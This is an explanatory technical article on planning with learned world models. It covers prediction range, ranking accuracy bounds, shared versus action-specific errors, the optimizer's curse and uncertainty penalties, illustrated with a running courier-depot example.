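| Source of predictions | Success, target 5 steps ahead | Success, target 20 steps ahead |
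| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator (exact) | 92% | 41% |
| Learned world model | 76% | 40% |

Exact prediction added 16 percentage points when the target was near and only one when it was far. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the learned model used distance between encodings and the simulator used distance between positions. But the simulator's fall from 92% to 41% cannot come from prediction error, because its predictions were exact.

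Alrasheed and colleagues blame the score, which relies on good actions always bringing the state closer to the target. A gripper may have to move around an object before it can grasp it, just as the van has to drive south to join the motorway. But detours are only part of the explanation, because distance to the target fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations. Five steps also make little difference to the distance when the goal is far away. In one task, the best random sequence scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps away. With scores so close together, small errors can change which sequence ranks first.

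A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended it from five to ten for V-JEPA 2.1, but training on longer rollouts didn't extend it further. On three tasks that the planner always failed, searching through ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 attempts.

Predicting further ahead helped. When the rollout was twenty steps long and the target was twenty steps away, the expert's actions beat every random sequence, even for the drawer. That is a fairly easy test, because most random movements are useless. When the alternatives were slight variations on the expert's actions, about 12% of them scored better than the originals. A planner's last rounds of search are closer to this harder test, because all the remaining candidates are similar.

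The gains carried over to complete tasks. The next table gives the success of the V-JEPA 2.1 planner on sixteen tasks.

| Target | Rollout | New observation after each step? | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of finished task | 5 steps | no | 23% |
| Picture of finished task | 5 steps | yes | 30% |
| Picture of finished task | 30 steps | no | 36% |
| Picture of finished task | 30 steps, fewer candidates | yes | 47% |
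| Picture of finished task | 30 steps | yes | 52% |
| Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | yes | 76% |

The planner with fewer candidates used as much computation as the five-step planner, so the rise from 30% to 47% comes from allocating that computation differently. Observing and replanning helped more with long rollouts (16 points) than with short ones (7 points). Even after a new observation, a planner with short rollouts still compares a result predicted only five steps ahead with a distant goal.

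Near subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert who had already completed the same task from the same starting position. A working robot wouldn't have them. LeCun also leaves open how a system could learn to divide a task into subgoals. Subgoals alone weren't enough, however. In an earlier comparison on four tasks, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of attempts.

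A separate policy can also narrow the search. Alrasheed and colleagues used π₀, a model that turns images and an instruction directly into actions, to propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted the result of each sequence, and the robot began the one whose predicted result was closest to a nearby subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77% and did not fall on any task. On variants of the training tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, it stayed close to zero, at 6%, because ranking the proposals doesn't help when all eight are bad.

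All the complete tasks used one simulated arm. Recordings of a real arm gave reliable ranges of zero to five steps, but those steps cover different lengths of time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On a type of robot it hadn't been trained on, the released V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions well for targets one step ahead, but its rankings were close to chance for targets ten steps ahead.

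### Should the goal be separate from the world model?

LeCun's design puts the goal in a module of its own, with a cost in two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed function that covers basic drives such as avoiding damage. TC is the critic, which learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so the program doesn't have to run the world model to the end of a task. Another module, the configurator, changes the weights on the parts of the cost to direct the system towards a subgoal.

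This separation lets one world model serve many goals, as the depot's did when the clinic decided to close at noon. It also lets the program evaluate an action without trying it. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards it receives after acting. A program that already has the cost function can apply it to predicted states.

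Zhang and colleagues make the argument for reuse mathematically, for many tasks that share the same dynamics but have different, known rewards. A planner that learns the dynamics from K episodes has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are, because every episode provides information relevant to all of them. For a learner that imitates experts, the worst-case loss grows with the number of tasks, since each demonstration shows what to do in only one. But planning does better only when there are very many tasks. The number required grows with the fourth power of the task length, and for tasks of ten steps that power is already 10,000. The theorem also compares planning with imitation, so it doesn't show that a planner should keep its goal out of the world model's training.

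LeCun also fixes the intrinsic cost to stop the system's behaviour from drifting as it learns. But a fixed goal can still be a bad one. According to the essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the design could lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on this module. The intrinsic cost also isn't fully separate from the parts that learn, because it takes its input from the perception module and the world model. If training changes how they represent a spoiled load of vaccine, a fixed cost function may stop penalizing it.

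The argument for training the encoder and the goal score together starts from the poor results of distance scores. V-JEPA's training rewards an encoder for making video predictable, but not for making the distance between states reflect how much work it takes to get from one to the other. Joint training can reward the encoder for this. It can also make prediction easier, because the model has to predict only what affects the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues mention two families of this kind: TD-MPC2, which learns its representation jointly with the objective it plans for, and value-equivalent models, which preserve the returns of actions but not the futures that produce them.

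Such a model may be useless for a new goal. Suppose the depot trains a model only to predict whether vaccine will arrive by noon. It learns probabilities of 0.8 for the motorway and 0.6 for the back road, but nothing in its training requires it to distinguish a late delivery from a lost one. If the clinic then agrees to accept late deliveries, the back road becomes the better choice, but the program can't determine this without that distinction. A program with a separate model that predicts arrival times would need only the new utilities.

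Planning programs differ in how much they separate learning about the world from the goal. LeCun's design lets the cost function influence how perception and the world model learn, and its configurator adjusts both to suit the current task. V-JEPA 2-AC is closer to full separation, since its goal is an image and its training involved no rewards. Alrasheed and colleagues tested only predictors on frozen encoders, so the short ranges they found may not apply to jointly trained systems. They suggest running the same test on those systems, and varying the rollout length before attributing a short range to the representation.

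## How accurate must predictions be for the ranking to be right?

The courier program predicts a 0.88 chance of success for the back road and 0.80 for the motorway, so it ranks the back road first. The margin of 0.08 determines how large the prediction errors can be before the ranking is wrong. If the back road's prediction is correct but the motorway's true chance is 0.85, the back road is still the better choice. The two roads tie if the motorway's true chance is 0.88, and above that the program sends the van by the worse road.

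An error that moves every value by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, just as a change of baseline doesn't. But errors in opposite directions add up. If the predicted values are 0.88 for the back road and 0.80 for the motorway, and the true values are 0.83 and 0.85, each prediction is off by only 0.05. Either error alone would leave the ranking unchanged, but together they reverse it.

Some probabilities also need less accuracy than others. If p is the back road's chance of getting the van there on time, and the van is otherwise an hour late, the back road is worth 0.7 + 0.3p. This falls to the motorway's value of 0.80 when p drops from 0.6 to one third. The program can therefore overestimate p by almost 0.27 before the ranking reverses, compared with an error of 0.08 for the motorway's chance. The back road allows a larger error because arriving on time is worth only 0.3 more than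 arriving late, while on the motorway the alternative to arriving on time is never arriving, a difference of 1.

### How large a margin is enough?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, extend this reasoning to plans with many steps. Let Ĵ₁ and Ĵ₀ be the predicted values of two plans, J₁ and J₀ their true values, and ε₁ and ε₀ the most by which each prediction can be wrong. The true value of plan 1 is at least Ĵ₁ − ε₁, and the true value of plan 0 is at most Ĵ₀ + ε₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

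J₁ − J₀ ≥ (Ĵ₁ − Ĵ₀) − ε₁ − ε₀

Plan 1 is certain to be better than Plan 2 if its predicted margin exceeds the sum of the limits on the two prediction errors. Zhu and colleagues use this condition to decide when an agent should act on its world model's predictions. A ranking that doesn't meet the condition may still be right, because the errors may be smaller than their limits or partly cancel.

A program's regret, the value it loses by not choosing the best action, can be as large as the sum of the errors in two predictions. Suppose the program values both roads at 0.84, when the true value is 0.80 for the motorway and 0.88 for the other road. Each prediction is off by 0.04, but if the program breaks the tie in favor of the motorway, its regret is 0.08.

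The inequality also limits how much worse the chosen plan can be if prediction errors reverse the ranking. If the errors could total 0.10 and the predicted margin is 0.08, the chosen plan can be at most 0.02 worse than the other.

To use the condition, the depot needs a figure for ε. At each step of a plan, the model can predict the wrong reward or the wrong probabilities for the next state. The harm from wrong probabilities is at most their error multiplied by the gap between the best and worst futures that the model predicts from there. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event. If a plan has H steps with rewards between 0 and R, and every reward prediction is within ε_r and every transition prediction within ε_p, then

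ε = H · ε_r + ½ · H(H − 1) · R · ε_p

A ten-step plan with rewards of up to 1 per step can earn at most 10. If a model predicts rewards exactly but has a transition error of 0.01 per step, its error in the first transition can shift the plan's predicted value by up to 0.09, because the nine remaining rewards are worth at most 9 in total. The error in the second can shift it by up to 0.08, and so on down to 0.01 for the ninth, which adds up to 0.45. Two such plans can each be off by this much, so the margin between them must exceed 0.9 to guarantee the right ranking.

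The required margin grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For 20 steps, it must exceed 3.8 out of a possible 20. For 100 steps, it must exceed 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is almost useless even though each prediction is still within one percentage point.

A model's error can come close to the worst case the formula allows for. In one example, the true reward is 0 at the first step and 1 at each later step. The model wrongly predicts that every transition has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives no reward from then on. Over ten steps, it underestimates the total reward by about 0.438, just under the bound of 0.45.

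A tighter version of the bound averages the errors over the situations that a plan leads to. But accurate predictions about actions the system has already taken may not make the ranking right, because the error can lie in actions it has never tried. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent whose world model predicts that every action will fail. The agent takes one that does fail, so the model's prediction for that action is correct, even though another action could have succeeded. Likewise, if roadworks end and the motorway's chance of success rises to 0.95, a program that keeps choosing the back road can predict every delivery correctly and get no sign that its ranking is now wrong.

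Smaller margins also take more data to detect. After n trips on a road with a success rate of about 0.80, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.4/√n. With 100 trips, that is 0.04, half the courier's margin. If the margin were 0.04, the depot would need 400 trips for the same confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove that the data needed must grow in proportion to one over the square of the margin when a system has to tell a small advantage from an equally small disadvantage.

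### Harmful small errors and harmless large ones

The size of a prediction error says little about its effect on the ranking, as two constructions by Zhu and colleagues show.

A small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.500 and action B with probability 0.495, but the model predicts 0.500 for A and 0.505 for B. The model then ranks B first because of an error of one percentage point. Any error, however small, can reverse the ranking if the actions' true success probabilities are close enough. The regret from choosing B in this example is also small, at 0.005 if success is worth 1.

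In the other construction, each result has two features, and only one affects the reward. The model always predicts that feature correctly but gets the other wrong. For example, a courier model might predict every arrival time correctly but always predict a red van when the van is white. Such a model gives zero probability to every state that can occur, so its total variation error is 1, the maximum. It still gets the value of every action right, so it ranks the actions correctly.

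A model can therefore be accurate enough for one comparison but not for another. If the courier's value errors could total 0.10, the depot can trust the program's ranking of the back road above waiting, where the margin is 0.18, but not its ranking of the back road above the motorway.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Making the same error in every action's predicted state may change the ranking, because the goal score that converts states into values can turn equal errors in state into unequal errors in value. Errors cancel in the comparison if they change every action's value by the same amount.

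Suppose plan A would leave the van 1 km short of the clinic and plan B would leave it 2 km past. If each plan's score is its squared distance from the clinic, where lower is better, A scores 1 and B scores 4, so A is better. Suppose the model predicts every position 2 km too far back. It then predicts that the van will stop 3 km short under A and at the clinic under B, which gives scores of 9 and 0. The ranking reverses, even though the model makes the same error for both plans and correctly predicts the distance between the two stopping points.

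If the model instead places both vans 2 km to the side of the road, each squared distance goes up by 4. The costs are 5 and 8, and A stays ahead. A shared error changes the ranking only if it points at least partly along the differences between the candidates. For squared distance, if d is the shared error and pᵢ and pⱼ are two predicted states, the error changes the gap between their costs by

2 · d · (pᵢ − pⱼ)

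where the dot between d and the bracket is the scalar product, which is zero when the two are at right angles.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, derived this formula and measured how much of the error in real models is shared. They began with many action sequences from the same starting state. Let pⱼ be the predicted result of sequence j and zⱼ the encoding of its real result, and let p̄ and z̄ be the averages over all the sequences. Then

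average of |pⱼ − zⱼ|² = |p̄ − z̄|² + average of |(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)|²

The term |p̄ − z̄|² is the shared part of the error, and the rest is specific to each action. For example, suppose three plans take a van 2, 4 and 6 km, but the model predicts 7, 8 and 9 km. The average squared error is 16.67. The shared part is 16, because the average prediction is 4 km too high, and the action-specific part is 0.67.

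Min and colleagues tested four world models on four simulated tasks: pushing an object into place (PushT), moving between positions (TwoRoom), bringing an arm's joints to set angles (Reacher) and moving a block (Cube). For each task they used 256 starting states and 300 candidate action sequences per state. The candidates came from the last round of a cross-entropy search with a fifth model, LeWorldModel. They ran every candidate in the simulator to find its actual result.

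The shared part of the prediction error was larger than the action-specific part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues then used the real results to correct one part at a time and ranked the candidates again. In six of those 14 cases, correcting the action-specific part led to a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more prediction error. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16 cases, but many comparisons were inconclusive.

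These figures from an earlier sample of 64 starting states show how large the mismatch can be for DINO-WM, one of the four models, on Reacher. A rank correlation of 1 means that the goal score orders the candidates exactly as their true distance from the goal does, and 0 means no relation.

| Part corrected | Squared error removed | Rank correlation | True error of the top 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
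| None | 0% | 0.633 | 1.265 |
| Shared | 92.4% | 0.635 | 1.406 |
| Action-specific | 7.6% | 0.836 | 0.906 |
| Both | 100% | 0.700 | 1.406 |

Removing the error shared across actions, which was 92.4% of the total, hardly changed the rank correlation and made the top 30 slightly worse. Removing the other 7.6%, which was specific to each action, helped a lot. Removing both gave worse results than removing only the action-specific error, so the shared error must have been partly offsetting a fault in the goal score.

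Correcting the action-specific part takes more information than correcting the shared part, because it requires the real result of every candidate rather than a single average. The comparison shows which errors affect the choice, but not which would be easier to fix. A system that is still choosing can't make either correction because it doesn't have the real results.

A separate study by Min and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. They used LeWorldModel's predictions, averaged the 30 best-scoring action sequences and ran the average in the simulator. Correcting the shared part gave the better result on PushT and Reacher, while the results on TwoRoom and Cube were inconclusive. Averaging can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies, because the top 30 sequences on PushT and Reacher also looked better with the shared part corrected when each ran separately. The studies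 also differed in their models and candidates, so the reason they disagree is unclear.

The formula for shared errors also doesn't explain where the six cases occur. Min and colleagues measured how far the shared error pointed along the differences between candidates, and the values for the six cases overlapped with those for the other ten.

The size of each part also depends on which candidates are compared. In another test with only four sequences per start, the action-specific part was larger in 15 of 16 cases. The last round of a search leaves similar candidates, so it makes sense that they share more of their error. The claim that most of a model's error is shared is therefore incomplete unless it describes the actions being compared.

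### Lower error without better choices

A model can become much more accurate during training without ranking actions much better. Min and colleagues followed LeWorldModel through ten rounds of training, with one training run per task. Prediction error fell by 82% on PushT, 68% on TwoRoom and 28% on Cube, and most of the improvement was in the shared part of the error. The rank correlation clearly improved only on PushT, where it rose from 0.056 to 0.188.

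Prediction error can even fall because a model has lost information the planner needs. When Min and colleagues removed the part of training that keeps the encodings of different states distinct, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the planner succeeded less often on every task. If all states have nearly the same encoding, the next encoding is easy to predict, but the planner can't use it to tell success from failure.

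*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compared four world models that steered a simulated robot around fixed and moving obstacles. The robot sensed distances with lidar, a laser rangefinder, and every model used the same planner.

| World model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent model | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
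| Physics formula with learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned without physics | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The recurrent model had half the error of the model without physics but earned only slightly more reward. The ensemble had the second-lowest error and the worst results. Increasing the training data for the model without physics from 25 to 400 episodes cut its error by a factor of 3.4 but raised its average reward only from −2.27 to −2.13.

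Wang calls the three single models statistically equivalent, but the test counted rewards as equivalent if they were within one unit of each other, about a quarter of their typical range. The test could easily miss a modest benefit from better predictions. Wang also limits the conclusion to tasks where the system can't observe everything that matters and penalties change abruptly, as they do at a collision. In fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, better predictions tend to go with better planning.

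### Scoring what really happened

A poor ranking can come from wrong predictions or from a goal score that misjudges correct ones. Min and colleagues separated these causes by scoring the same candidates twice, once by their predicted results and once by encodings of their real results. If the ranking improves with the real results, the predictions were part of the problem. If it stays poor, the encoding or the goal score is at fault, and better predictions alone can't fix it.

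For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation with the true distance from the goal changed as follows.

| Task | Scoring predicted results | Scoring real results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the goal score ranked real results almost perfectly, so wrong predictions caused most of the loss. On PushT, correct predictions would help a great deal, but the score would still rank some candidates wrongly. On Cube, the score was almost useless for identifying the better candidates, even when it was computed from the real results.

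The result on Cube was the same with all five models. The true best 30 candidates were clearly better than a random 30, so the candidates weren't all equally good. Ties don't explain the result either. In 155 of the 256 newer starting states, all 300 candidates ended at different distances from the goal, and the correlations for the four models tested there were still between −0.062 and 0.064. The earlier experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues found that distance scores can fail under perfect prediction when the goal is many steps away. On Cube, the score failed to rank final results that were already available.

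LeWorldModel's planner nevertheless succeeded in about 64% of Cube episodes. The test used candidates from the last round of a search, so the score may have helped to discard worse ones in earlier rounds. Luck probably helped too, since random actions succeeded 43% of the time in a Cube task used in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

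### Predicting only what affects value

Value-equivalent models can contain any error that doesn't change a value. Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out the principle behind them in 2020, and Wang summarizes it as matching the model to the world only on quantities relevant to value.

Such a model can be far from the truth. In the courier example, the model in this table never predicts a late delivery, but all its values are correct.

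| Action | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Value under both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back road | on time 0.6, late 0.4 | on time 0.88, never 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | on time 0.8, never 0.2 | on time 0.8, never 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Waiting | late 1 | on time 0.7, never 0.3 | 0.70 |

The model replaces each late delivery with a gamble worth 0.7. All the results it predicts for waiting are impossible, but the program still ranks the actions perfectly as long as a late delivery is also worth 0.7.

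If the clinic closes at noon, the back road's true value falls to 0.60, below the motorway's 0.80. The model's value for the back road stays at 0.88 because none of its predictions include lateness. The program therefore takes the back road, with a regret of 0.20.

Training the model for both goals removes the problem, but the model must then have the probabilities of all three possible results right. To get an action's value right for the noon goal, it needs the right probability of arriving on time. To get the value right for the original goal as well, it also needs the right probability of arriving late. The probability of never arriving must then be right too, because the three add up to 1. The model can still ignore details that neither goal depends on, such as the color of the van. Value equivalence therefore suits a system whose possible goals are few and known before training.

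### Training a model to rank

A model can be even less accurate if it only has to rank actions, because the values it predicts can be wrong as long as they are in the right order. Wang tried twice to train a model to rank actions by adding a penalty for putting two action sequences in the wrong order, but both attempts failed.

In one attempt, the order treated as correct came from the model's own rollouts. Training collapsed, and the model learned to predict the same rollout for every action, which satisfied the penalty but gave the planner no information. In the other, the correct order came from running the sequences in the simulator. Prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the action the model ranked first differed from the best one 94% of the time, no less often than before.

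Wang blames a bias shared by all the predictions, caused by things the robot couldn't observe, such as the future movements of obstacles. This is hard to square with a bound sketched in the same paper, in which shared errors in cost do no harm. For two candidates whose true costs differ by Δ, and whose action-specific errors are uncorrelated and have an average square of D, it amounts to

chance of ranking them wrongly ≤ 2D / Δ²

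With the courier's margin of 0.08 and typical action-specific errors of 0.02, the chance of picking the wrong action is at most 12.5%, however large the shared error is. A shared error in cost therefore can't explain why the model picked the wrong action 94% of the time.

Hidden obstacles could still cause ranking errors if they affect the candidate actions differently, such as by blocking one path but not another. Training on rankings wouldn't remove these errors if nothing in the model's input indicates where the obstacles will be.

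A gentler method has had better results. Wang and colleagues found that a model's prediction can be closer to a recorded result when they give the model a slightly different action from the one that produced that result. When they ran such actions in the simulator, the outcomes were further from the recorded result than the original action's outcome. A planner with the recorded result as its goal would therefore rank the wrong action higher. Their method, Action-Consequence Alignment, searches for these misleading actions during training and adds a penalty if their average error over a batch of examples is lower than that of the recorded actions. The model is still trained to predict what happened, so it can't meet the training objective by abandoning accurate prediction altogether.

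The method raised success in all 12 comparisons, across two base models and six versions of the four tasks. For LeWorldModel, success rose from 67% to 72% on Reacher and from 81.0% to 83.2% on PushT. The largest gain was from 82.0% to 95.8%, for the other base model on a stricter version of TwoRoom. Each figure comes from one trained model with five random seeds for the planner, so the smaller gains could be due to random variation in training.

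Min and colleagues found less benefit when they trained LeWorldModel's predictor with six different objectives in 72 runs. One problem was that squared error can reward a model for predicting that all actions have similar results. Let c be the cosine between the predicted and true action-specific differences, which is 1 if they point the same way, and let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones. The action-specific error, as a fraction of the true differences' squared size, is

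Q = (1 − c²) + (g − c)²

If c is 0.5, predicted differences of the correct size (g = 1) give an error of 1. Halving their size reduces the error to 0.75 but doesn't correct their direction. On PushT, further training with squared error cut g from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 steps ahead, without clearly improving the direction.

Some objectives did reduce the action-specific error, but it is unclear whether this improved planning. On Reacher, training on the change from each state to the next reduced this error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training for the same number of updates. The planner's success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, but the interval ranged from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 3.5, so the better predictions may have helped or hurt.

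## Why does the top-ranked action tend to disappoint, and what corrects for it?

Even if a program's predictions are right on average, the action it ranks first tends to turn out worse than predicted. Suppose two roads are both worth 0.80, and the program's estimate for each is independently either 0.76 or 0.84, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the program picks the road with the higher estimate, and three times out of four at least one estimate is 0.84. The chosen road's estimate therefore averages 0.82, although the road is worth only 0.80.

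Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It results from choosing the action with the highest estimate, because an action is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

### How large is the effect?

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three actions are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

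The disappointment is smaller when the actions' true values are further apart, because the best action then needs less luck to rank first. The 2006 paper understated how much disappointment remains because of a mistake in its simulation, so these figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best action |
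| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22, less than half the correct one. (In the top row all three actions are equally good, so 0.33 is just the chance of picking any particular one.)

The disappointment grows slowly as the number of options increases. The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options. At the depot, 100 trips on a road gave a standard error of about 0.04. If the depot tried 30 roads that were all worth 0.80, the top-ranked one would look worth about 0.88. That lead of 0.08 is the same as the back road's lead over the motorway.

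In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that a decision may be the best one available even though its estimated value is too high. His example is a decision tree, where someone picks the better-looking of two options in each possible situation and then averages the estimated values across situations, which doesn't remove the bias. If every situation offers two roads like those in the opening example, each situation looks worth 0.82 on average, and so does the whole tree. A depot that used this figure to decide whether to run the service at all could make a bad decision, even if it always chose the right road.

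### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a view of what such actions are usually worth before anyone looks at the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the true values and the errors both follow normal curves, the corrected value is

v = m + b · (V − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here V is the estimate and s is its standard error. The prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, which measures how much the true values differ from one action to the next. The correction keeps a fraction b of the estimate's distance from the prior mean. When three actions are all worth exactly zero, τ is 0, so b is 0 and every estimate shrinks to zero, the correct value.

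Suppose the depot adds a hill road, and the true values of roads in the area average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The table gives the corrected values twice, once with a standard error of 0.04 for every road and once with unequal standard errors.

| Road | Estimate | Corrected, equal errors | Unequal standard errors | Corrected, unequal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill road | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.824 |
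| Back road | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.864 |
| Motorway | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.800 |

With equal errors, b is 0.5 for every road. The estimates move closer together but stay in the same order, so the depot makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. With unequal errors, b is 0.2 for the hill road, which few vans have tried, and 0.8 for the back road, so the back road moves into first place.

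A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a cruder example. Someone labels ten boxes of gold coins with the number of coins in each. One label, 50, is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best.

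The effect on choices can be large. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post by the blogger titotal, simulates charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for some charities and 200 for others, which the post calls "speculative". Choosing the highest estimate picked a speculative charity 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. The formula gives a b of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the speculative group.

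If the prior is right, choosing the action with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the disappointment back. Another reader of the earlier post objected that it should, because the correction only produces a new set of estimates. The original estimates are unbiased for a given true value, but the chooser knows only the estimates. A corrected estimate is the average true value among all cases with the estimates the chooser has seen, so picking the highest one adds no bias.

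*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that the correction leads to choices that are, on average, at least as good as those based on the uncorrected estimates. Given any set of estimates, the action with the highest corrected value has the highest average true value.

### Where does the prior come from?

The hill road fell behind because the depot believed that roads rarely differ much. If the true values had a standard deviation above about 0.108 instead of 0.04, the corrected values would put the hill road first again. So if the depot doesn't know how much roads differ, the formula can't settle whether the hill road should come first.

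The charity evaluator GiveWell made a stronger version of this objection in a 2011 essay, quoted in a comment on titotal's post. GiveWell agreed that rough estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but argued that a formal calculation can rarely do this well and that most attempts adjust far too little. It preferred charities with strong evidence to those with weak evidence of much larger benefits.

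The main reply is to estimate the prior from past cases. Estimates vary both because roads differ and because measurements are noisy, and if the errors are independent, the two variances add. If the depot's estimates for many roads have a variance of 0.0032 and each has a standard error of 0.04, noise accounts for 0.0016 of the variance. That leaves 0.0016 for τ², so τ is 0.04. *SAGE* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a system that tests changes to a language model's prompts and keeps the best. The noise was larger than the true differences between changes, so the correction removed more than half of each winner's distance from the average.

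In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work on online experiments at Meta. They accept that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection, and adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. In their 2026 version, they report less bias than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated the assumptions. This answers the concern about the prior for a company that has run many similar experiments, but it doesn't help much with an action unlike anything the system has tried, because nobody knows which past cases belong in the prior.

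The exact shape of the prior affects the size of the correction more than its direction. Vaeth (2025) proves that noisier estimates should move closer to the prior mean if the prior is symmetric and log-concave (roughly, it has a single peak and no heavy tails) and the noise is symmetric with a single-peaked density.

The depot can also avoid needing a prior by splitting its data. It picks a road using the first 50 trips on each, then estimates the winner's value from the other 50. Luck in the first half affects which road wins but not the results in the second half, so the new estimate is unbiased. However, the depot then chooses a road using only half the data. The economists Andrews and Kitagawa instead use all the data to derive confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won.

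Both methods correct the winner's value, but they don't help the depot decide between a well-tested road and a barely tested one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that, in experiments, the best correction depends on whether the aim is an accurate estimate or low regret.

### When a search exploits the world model

A planner can compare far more than 30 options. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner described earlier, scored 800 action sequences in each of ten rounds. If 800 equally good candidates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

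Errors in a world model can be worse than random noise because they repeat in every search. Suppose the courier program searches 800 routes with a map that still shows a bridge that a flood has washed away. Only four routes use the bridge, so the map's average error is small. But those four look 20 minutes faster than the rest, so the program ranks one of them first. If it uses the cross-entropy method, it then draws new candidates close to the best ones so far, and soon most candidates cross the missing bridge. Searching again doesn't help, because the map still shows the bridge. Researchers call this exploitation of the model.

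A more thorough search can therefore lead to a worse choice. A small sample of routes might have missed the bridge altogether.

Zhu and colleagues list short rollouts as one response in earlier research. A shorter rollout leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. Cutting the ten-step plan in the previous section's example to five steps lowers its largest possible error from 0.45 to 0.10. But a short rollout omits later results. In experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, 30-step rollouts worked better than five-step ones when the goal was a picture of the finished task. So the best length depends on how quickly the model's errors grow and how soon the effects that matter appear.

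### Penalizing uncertainty

Another response is pessimism, which means lowering an action's score when its prediction looks unreliable. The system trains several world models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement:

score = average prediction − λ · disagreement

Suppose three models' predicted values for the hill road are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.80, and their predicted values for the back road are 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. The averages are 0.92 and 0.88. If disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest prediction, and we subtract λ = 0.5 times that gap from each average, the hill road scores 0.82 and the back road 0.87.

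Here pessimism gives the same ranking as shrinkage, but the two methods differ for actions that look bad. If the hill road's estimate were 0.70, shrinkage with the earlier prior would raise it to 0.78, because bad luck probably explains part of the low estimate, while the pessimistic penalty of 0.10 would lower it to 0.60. A pessimistic program therefore avoids the missing bridge if its models disagree about the bridge, but it may never try a good road it knows little about.

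All of this depends on the models disagreeing where the planner's errors matter. If they were all trained on the same old map, they will agree about the bridge even when the map is wrong.

Wang tested the penalty on the simulated robot that steers around obstacles, and it made the robot less safe. Wang kept the world model and planner fixed and changed only the risk term in the score. With no risk term, the robot collided in 26% of episodes.

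| Risk signal | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between models | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Predicted time to collision | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Smallest predicted lidar distance | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The AUC is the chance that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen dangerous case than for a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement correlated only weakly with collisions (about 0.11). It was high where the robot's movement was hard to predict, but collisions happen near obstacles, and a predictable path can run very close to one. Penalizing disagreement pushed the robot towards such paths.

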